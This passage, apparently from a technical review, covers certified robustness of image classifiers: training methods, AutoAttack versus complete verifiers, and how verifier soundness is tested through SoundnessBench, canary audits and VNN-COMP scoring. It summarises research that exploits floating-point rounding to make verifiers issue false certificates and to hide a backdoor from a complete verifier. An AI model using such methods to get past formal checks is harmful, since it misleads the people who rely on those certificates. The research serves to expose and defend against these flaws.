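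De Palma and colleagues point out that these figures come from different attacks, MN-BaB's for SABR and AutoAttack for PGD training. SABR has 77 undecided images, so AutoAttack could in principle lower its accuracy to 35.34%, below that of the PGD-trained network. A stronger attack on the PGD-trained network could equally widen SABR's lead, so it is unknown which network is more robust.

The 0.18-point lead in attack accuracy may also reflect random variation between training runs, since it comes from one run of each method. Over three runs with different random seeds, SABR's certified accuracy at this radius averaged 34.97% with a standard deviation of 0.62 points.

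CTBench's PGD-trained network was also a weak baseline. Melis and colleagues trained the same architecture with PGD for 30 epochs instead of CTBench's 240, using a different optimiser, and reached 42.55% accuracy under AutoAttack. These changes raised attack accuracy by 6.62 points, far more than SABR's lead. In CTBench, the network trained with EDAC reached 42.48%. De Palma and colleagues obtained 37.76% on this architecture with N-FGSM, which trains on a noisy one-step attack. They suggest that regularisation matters here. CTBench penalised the absolute size of the weights, while they used weight decay, a common remedy for networks that lose robustness on test images late in training.

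MNIST at a radius of 0.3 provides better evidence for Mao and colleagues' claim. The TAPS network has a certified accuracy of 93.95%, and the PGD-trained network has an attack accuracy of 93.83%. TAPS is therefore more robust on this test set against any attack, although the guaranteed margin is only 12 images. The same reasoning does not show that TAPS is more robust than the EDAC network, which has an attack accuracy of 95.02%.

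### AutoAttack alongside α,β-CROWN

Melis and colleagues use AutoAttack on certifiably trained networks as well. Their method, AD-CERT, which they published in June 2026, builds on CTBench's code and replaces MTL-IBP's attack loss with a comparison between two networks:

(1 − α)·KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α·L_IBP

The teacher is a fixed, adversarially trained network, and the student is the network being trained. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities at the attacked image are from the teacher's at the original image, and is zero when they match.

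This gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 80% to one class and 10% to another, the best gap between the student's two scores is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the true class's lead grows, so it has no finite optimum. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother, which may explain why AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy than earlier ReLU networks in all five of the paper's settings.

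To evaluate a network, they run AutoAttack on every correctly classified image. They then try to certify the survivors with interval bounds, CROWN, α-CROWN and finally α,β-CROWN's branch and bound. The branch-and-bound stage may take 400 seconds and the whole process 1,000 seconds per image. Their main results are:

| Setting | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
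| MNIST 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

The attack accuracy here comes from AutoAttack alone, so these differences do not mean quite the same as those in CTBench. The last column includes any images that α,β-CROWN broke but AutoAttack did not, along with images on which the verifier ran out of time. It is therefore an upper bound on how much a complete search could improve on AutoAttack. The bound is only 0.02 points on MNIST at 0.1, but it is 3.31 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where a complete search could have a real advantage.

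Melis and colleagues' procedure nearly compares the two kinds of attack directly. They run the verifier on exactly the images that AutoAttack could not break, so every counterexample it returns is one that AutoAttack missed. Their tables count the images with counterexamples together with the timeouts. Separate counts would show how much a complete search adds to AutoAttack on each network.

Melis and colleagues retrained MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 35.42% under AutoAttack and certified accuracy averaged 35.05%, a gap of 0.37 points. CTBench, using PGD plus branch and bound, reported a gap of 0.61 points for MTL-IBP at this radius. If AutoAttack missed many counterexamples that the branch-and-bound search finds, the gap should be larger with AutoAttack. But the network weights and the verifier also differ, and certified accuracy had a standard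 deviation of 0.90 points over the three new runs, so this is only weak, indirect evidence against a large advantage for the search.

De Palma and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on published networks trained with MTL-IBP and two related methods. The highest accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.33% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 94.02% on MNIST at 0.3. In the same settings, CTBench's MTL-IBP networks had 67.69% and 94.55% under PGD plus branch and bound. Because the networks differ, we can't tell from these figures which attack is stronger.

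The gap between accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy is much wider when the bound has little influence on the trained network. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST, a rival method in which the student imitates the teacher's internal features. On TinyImageNet, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.66%, but α,β-CROWN certified only 23.57% of images, a difference of 9.09 points. Reducing α in AD-CERT has a similar effect on the same dataset. Clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack both rise as α falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, but certified accuracy rises only up to a point and then drops sharply.

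### Certified training tuned for attack accuracy

Certified training usually aims at the highest certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues instead tuned it for the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. Their main method, Exp-IBP, multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

L_attack^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α

They also introduced ForwAbs, a penalty on the size of the bounds that takes less compute. It starts with the width of the input box, multiplies by the absolute weights of each layer in turn, and ignores the ReLUs. The result is an upper limit on the width of the interval bounds at the output, and computing it requires only one extra pass through the network. Both methods used N-FGSM's one-step attack in the experiments below.

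The table shows the accuracy of CTBench's seven-layer architecture on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, averaged over five training runs. The last row gives the accuracy that interval bounds certify for the IBP-trained networks.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% |
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% |
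| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% |
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% |
| IBP, certified | 29.02% | 21.62% | 16.56% |

At 24/255, training with N-FGSM alone suffers catastrophic overfitting, and accuracy under AutoAttack falls almost to zero. Adding either form of bound prevents this. Exp-IBP beats five-step PGD at all three radii but never beats ten-step PGD.

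IBP-trained networks have the highest accuracy at the two larger radii, whichever attack is used. At 24/255, interval bounds certify an average of 16.56% of the images for these networks, while 15.14% survive AutoAttack for the networks trained with ten-step PGD. At 16/255, the figures are 21.62% and 21.13%.

The same rows provide the clearest evidence that, on purely bound-trained networks, a complete search would break almost no images that AutoAttack misses. At 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack is on average within 0.10 points of certified accuracy, even though the certificates come from the weakest verifier in common use. A complete search could therefore break at most one more image in a thousand. The gap is 0.17 points at 24/255 and 0.41 at 8/255.

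IBP training makes networks more robust than ten-step PGD training does, but much less accurate on clean images. At 16/255, clean accuracy averages 31.65% after IBP training and 58.44% after ten-step PGD training. The robustness advantage disappears on CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in 100 classes. At 24/255 on that dataset, networks correctly classify 6.15% of images under AutoAttack after ten-step PGD training and 3.78% after IBP training.

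Network depth also limits the approach. Before training, the average interval loss on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 is about 9 × 10⁵ for the seven-layer network and 2 × 10¹⁶ for an 18-layer residual network. De Palma and colleagues could not apply pure IBP training to the deeper network in their setup, and the certified methods performed worse relative to PGD training on that network.

Tuning for accuracy under attack can also remove the certificates that make the choice of attack unimportant. At 8/255, De Palma and colleagues' best setting for Exp-IBP, α = 0.005, gave 38.44% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is higher than for any certifiably trained network in CTBench at that radius, but interval bounds certified none of the images. A complete verifier might certify some of them, as MN-BaB did for the MTL-IBP network on which interval bounds had certified only 0.62%. Without that check, the only lower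 bound on robust accuracy is zero, and a stronger attack could reduce the 38.44% by an unknown amount.

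## Testing the verifiers themselves

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy only if the program that computes it is correct. A theoretically sound verifier can still certify a vulnerable input because of a rounding error or a bug, and the error will go unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample.

### Exact proofs and rounded networks

A proof of robustness usually treats the network as a function on real numbers. A computer rounds the result of every operation to a limited number of digits, so the final result can depend on the order of the operations. In single precision, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

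Rounding errors in the verifier can make a lower bound positive when the true minimum margin is negative. A correct proof about the real-valued function may also fail to hold for the deployed network, because rounding when the network runs can turn a tiny positive margin negative.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this into an attack on MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. It has three steps:

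1. Take an image that MIPVerify certifies and darken it until the verifier only just certifies it. The smallest margin in the box changes continuously with brightness, so at some brightness it is barely above zero.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the box where the margin is smallest.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to small patches of that point, and keep any that lower the margin as the real software computes it. Stop when the margin is negative.

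They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The table shows how many of the 32 images yielded a counterexample to MIPVerify's claim:

| Implementation | MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
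| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, most often with Winograd, a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors. In 18 of those 82 cases, the software already misclassified the point from step 2, so step 3 was unnecessary.

Jia and Rinard tuned each image to be barely robust, so this is not an error rate for ordinary test images. The largest margin their attack overcame was 0.00032. Few test images are likely to have a smallest margin that close to zero, so the effect on a network's certified accuracy is probably small.

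The risk is greater if the attacker also supplies the network. CROWN's loose bounds normally give it some protection. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. But Jia and Rinard built a two-class network in which one score is always 0.0000001 and the other, in exact arithmetic, is always 0. CROWN certified this network, even though rounding errors raised the second score above the first in all five implementations. Multiplying both scores by 10 million makes them look ordinary and enlarges the rounding errors by the same factor.

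In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used rounding errors to hide a backdoor from a leading complete verifier. They found that very small random changes to the weights defeat this attack, but they suspect that others exist. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic on the machine running them, and fooled every verifier they tested. The sum with 100 million shows how such a detector could work, because its result is 0 or 1 depending on the order of addition. A verifier can therefore correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic and be wrong about the deployed network.

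It is tempting to verify at a slightly larger radius or to demand a slightly larger margin. Jia and Rinard point out that neither gives a guarantee, because an attacker can scale the scores. They consider three more rigorous remedies:

- An exact solver works with fractions. It would probably be very slow, and its result applies only to a network that also runs exactly.
- Directed rounding always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The verifier must know how the deployed software does its arithmetic, and switching to Winograd could invalidate the result.
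- Quantization restricts neuron outputs to multiples of s₀ and weights to multiples of s₁. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the rounding error is always below half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum.

Binarized networks are an extreme case of quantization, so verifying them avoids this problem.

### Counterexamples planted to catch false certificates

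Ordinary bugs are hard to detect on difficult inputs because nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. The verifier Marabou certified every query in a set about vision transformers, and no competitor found a counterexample to any of them. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

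Zhou and colleagues therefore train networks with counterexamples that they know in advance. An easily found counterexample would be useless, since most verifiers run an attack first and would report it without attempting a proof. The construction works as follows:

1. For half of the images, choose a random point in the box and a random wrong class. Every coordinate of the point must differ from the original by at least a set fraction of the radius. The other half get no planted point, so developers cannot assume that every query has a counterexample.
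2. Train the network to misclassify the planted points, using the loss max(0, f_y − f_t + λ), where t is the chosen wrong class. The loss reaches zero once t leads by λ. Cross-entropy would keep widening the lead, which makes the point easier for attacks to find.
3. At the same time, use adversarial training on all the images to remove other counterexamples. These two goals conflict, and resisting a new perturbation can undo resistance to earlier ones. Each step therefore trains on perturbations from several recent passes through the data.
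4. Run a stronger attack. Discard any image on which it succeeds, and any whose planted point the network classifies correctly.

The resulting benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

A verifier passes a query with a planted counterexample if it finds the counterexample or runs out of time. A slow verifier can therefore pass despite bugs that would show up if it ran faster. The benchmark also cannot show how often a verifier is wrong on ordinary networks, which are not trained to hide counterexamples.

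Zimmermann and colleagues also planted counterexamples, but to test attacks, so a competent attack had to be able to find them.

### Canaries planted in the training data

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, from November 2026, plants wrong labels instead of counterexamples. A canary is a training image with unchanged pixels and a false label, usually the wrong class that another network rates most likely. The audit selects images that seem easy to push across a decision boundary, estimated by

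m(x) − ε·Σ|∂m/∂xᵢ|

where m is the true class's lead over the false one. Low values indicate vulnerable images. After training, the auditors keep only the canaries for which the network has learned the false label, then measure how often a 20-step PGD attack restores the original one.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with canaries making up 1% of the training data. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training. The radius is 8/255 except for randomized smoothing, which uses Euclidean distance.

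| Defence | Success of ordinary attack | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |
| Randomized smoothing | 8.25% | 46.80% | 26.92% |
| CROWN-IBP | 15.25% | 32.80% | 31.71% |

Canaries are much easier to attack than ordinary images under all five defences. Success rates on canaries also differ among the three adversarially trained networks, which ordinary attacks break about equally often. But attacking a canary moves the image back to its correct class, and similar training images with correct labels probably make this easier. A 91.10% success rate on canaries therefore does not mean that the network's accuracy on test images is overestimated.

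For the two certified defences, the audit also compared each restored canary with its certified radius, the distance within which the defence guarantees the prediction. No attack restored a label within that radius. But the certificates were much weaker for canaries than for ordinary images. With CROWN-IBP, the average certified radius was about 12/255 for ordinary images and 2/255 for canaries, and about 4.6% of canaries had no certified radius.

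The canary audit is only a mild test of the verifier, because it relies on an attack to find a counterexample, and a short PGD run could easily miss one. Zhou and colleagues plant points they know are counterexamples, so any certificate covering one of them is false.

### When two verifiers agree

Researchers can also run two verifiers on the same inputs. Mao and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with MN-BaB and OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier:

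| Radius | Both certify | Only one certifies | Neither certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 6,436 | 15 | 3,549 |
| 8/255 | 3,537 | 9 | 6,454 |

If the two verifiers had succeeded on unrelated sets of images, about 4,600 images at each radius would have been certified by exactly one of them. We should expect fewer disagreements than that anyway, because some images are easier than others for any verifier. A disagreement also need not be a contradiction, since one verifier may have run out of time.

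Mao and colleagues expected the two tools to agree closely because both rest on the same principles, but they also take the agreement as a sign that verification algorithms have matured. Their agreement is good evidence that the choice between these two tools hardly affects certified accuracy, but much weaker evidence that the certificates are correct. Two verifiers that use the same mistaken formula would issue the same false certificates, just as several attacks can all miss the same counterexamples.

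At 2/255, at most 15 images can have a false certificate from just one of the two tools, but the table doesn't limit how many images both tools could falsely certify. A different kind of method, such as an attack, provides a more informative check, because breaking a certified image proves that the verifier is wrong.

### How the 2026 competition scores answers

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. One mistake therefore cancels 15 correct answers, and guessing raises the expected score only if the guess has more than a 93.75% chance of counting as correct.

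The organisers usually do not know the right answer. If the tools disagree, the tool that reports a counterexample must supply it. The organisers run that input through the network with a fixed version of standard software and ignore the output the tool reported. The input must lie inside the allowed region, with no tolerance. If the resulting output also violates the property with no tolerance, the tool gets 10 points and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets 10 points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none.

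Earlier rounds allowed a tolerance on the constraints themselves. This enlarged the problem slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both be right. The new rule prevents that, but very close cases still depend on how the reference software rounds.

Eight tools received penalties, which are given for invalid or missing counterexamples as well as for false certificates. Agate had 955 penalties, and its developer reports a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one.

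A low penalty count is weak evidence that a verifier is sound, as SobolBox shows. It samples a network's outputs, searches near the extremes, and reports the property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound. Even so, 204 of them counted as correct in the main track, and the tool received only two penalties. Sound verifiers proved many of the 204 properties, so those do hold, but SobolBox had not proved any of them.

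A similar concern arises with a vision transformer benchmark, on which a verifier called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. Before the competition, the benchmark's developers removed inputs on which a strong PGD attack succeeded, and no competitor found a counterexample. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but under the competition's rules it would have received full marks even if some were false. Marabou's unsound 100% score in 2023 came from the same kind of benchmark.

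Two of the 2026 benchmarks are better at exposing errors. One consists of 100 random logical formulas with known answers, converted into networks much as in the reduction from 3-SAT. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, answered all 100 correctly. The other is a version of SoundnessBench. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every query in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of 60 queries, proved 14 and received one penalty. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then computes bounds without branching, found no counterexamples, as expected, because the networks were trained to hide them from PGD.

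### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN won the competition, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, about 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no penalties. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as some of α,β-CROWN's results show:

| Networks | Parameters | Queries solved |
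|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The VGG16 queries range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, so a verifier that solves them may still fail on a network of that size at the usual radii. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their radius of 1/255 applies to the whole image. The benchmark also excludes queries that simple bounds could settle. For both reasons, none of these shares is a certified accuracy.

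Certifiably trained networks can also be hard to verify. One benchmark draws 60 queries, many of them chosen for difficulty, from six networks trained with MTL-IBP, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them. On the full test sets, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 4.99% of images overall. The share ranged from 1.32% for one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 to 14.33% for another at 2/255.

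### Certificates that others can check

A counterexample is a single input, so checking it takes one run of the network. A typical certificate is only a program's report that its search found no case with a counterexample, so anyone relying on it has to repeat the search or trust the program.

A proof-producing verifier records enough of its reasoning for a separate, simpler program to check. The earlier two-neuron margin shows what the record might contain. At a = 1.5, the margin is 1 − 1.5·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 1.5·ReLU(−x − 0.5), and x lies between −1 and 1. The verifier splits on the first neuron and records one line for each case:

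- If x ≥ 0.5, the margin equals 0.25 + 1.5(1 − x).
- If x ≤ 0.5, the margin is at least 0.25 + 0.5(x + 1).

The terms 1 − x and x + 1 are never negative in the box, so the margin is at least 0.25 in both cases. A checker has to confirm that the two cases cover the box, that the formulas follow from the network's weights, and that the added terms cannot be negative. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the numbers 1.5 and 0.5, so bugs in that part of the program cannot make the checker accept a false certificate. The checker can also compute with exact fractions, because every stored weight is a fraction.

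Such proofs can be very long, because a full record needs an entry for every case the search closed. *Beta-CROWN* averaged 208,000 cases per query. A better encoding is unlikely to make all proofs short, because if every robust input had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Zhou and colleagues also note that each proof-producing method works with a particular verifier, so it cannot test the many tools that produce no proofs. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs of robustness as a long-term goal for the competition. Even a proof checked with exact fractions would apply only to the network computed without rounding. To cover the deployed network, it would also have to show that the smallest margin exceeds the largest error that rounding could cause on the machine running it.
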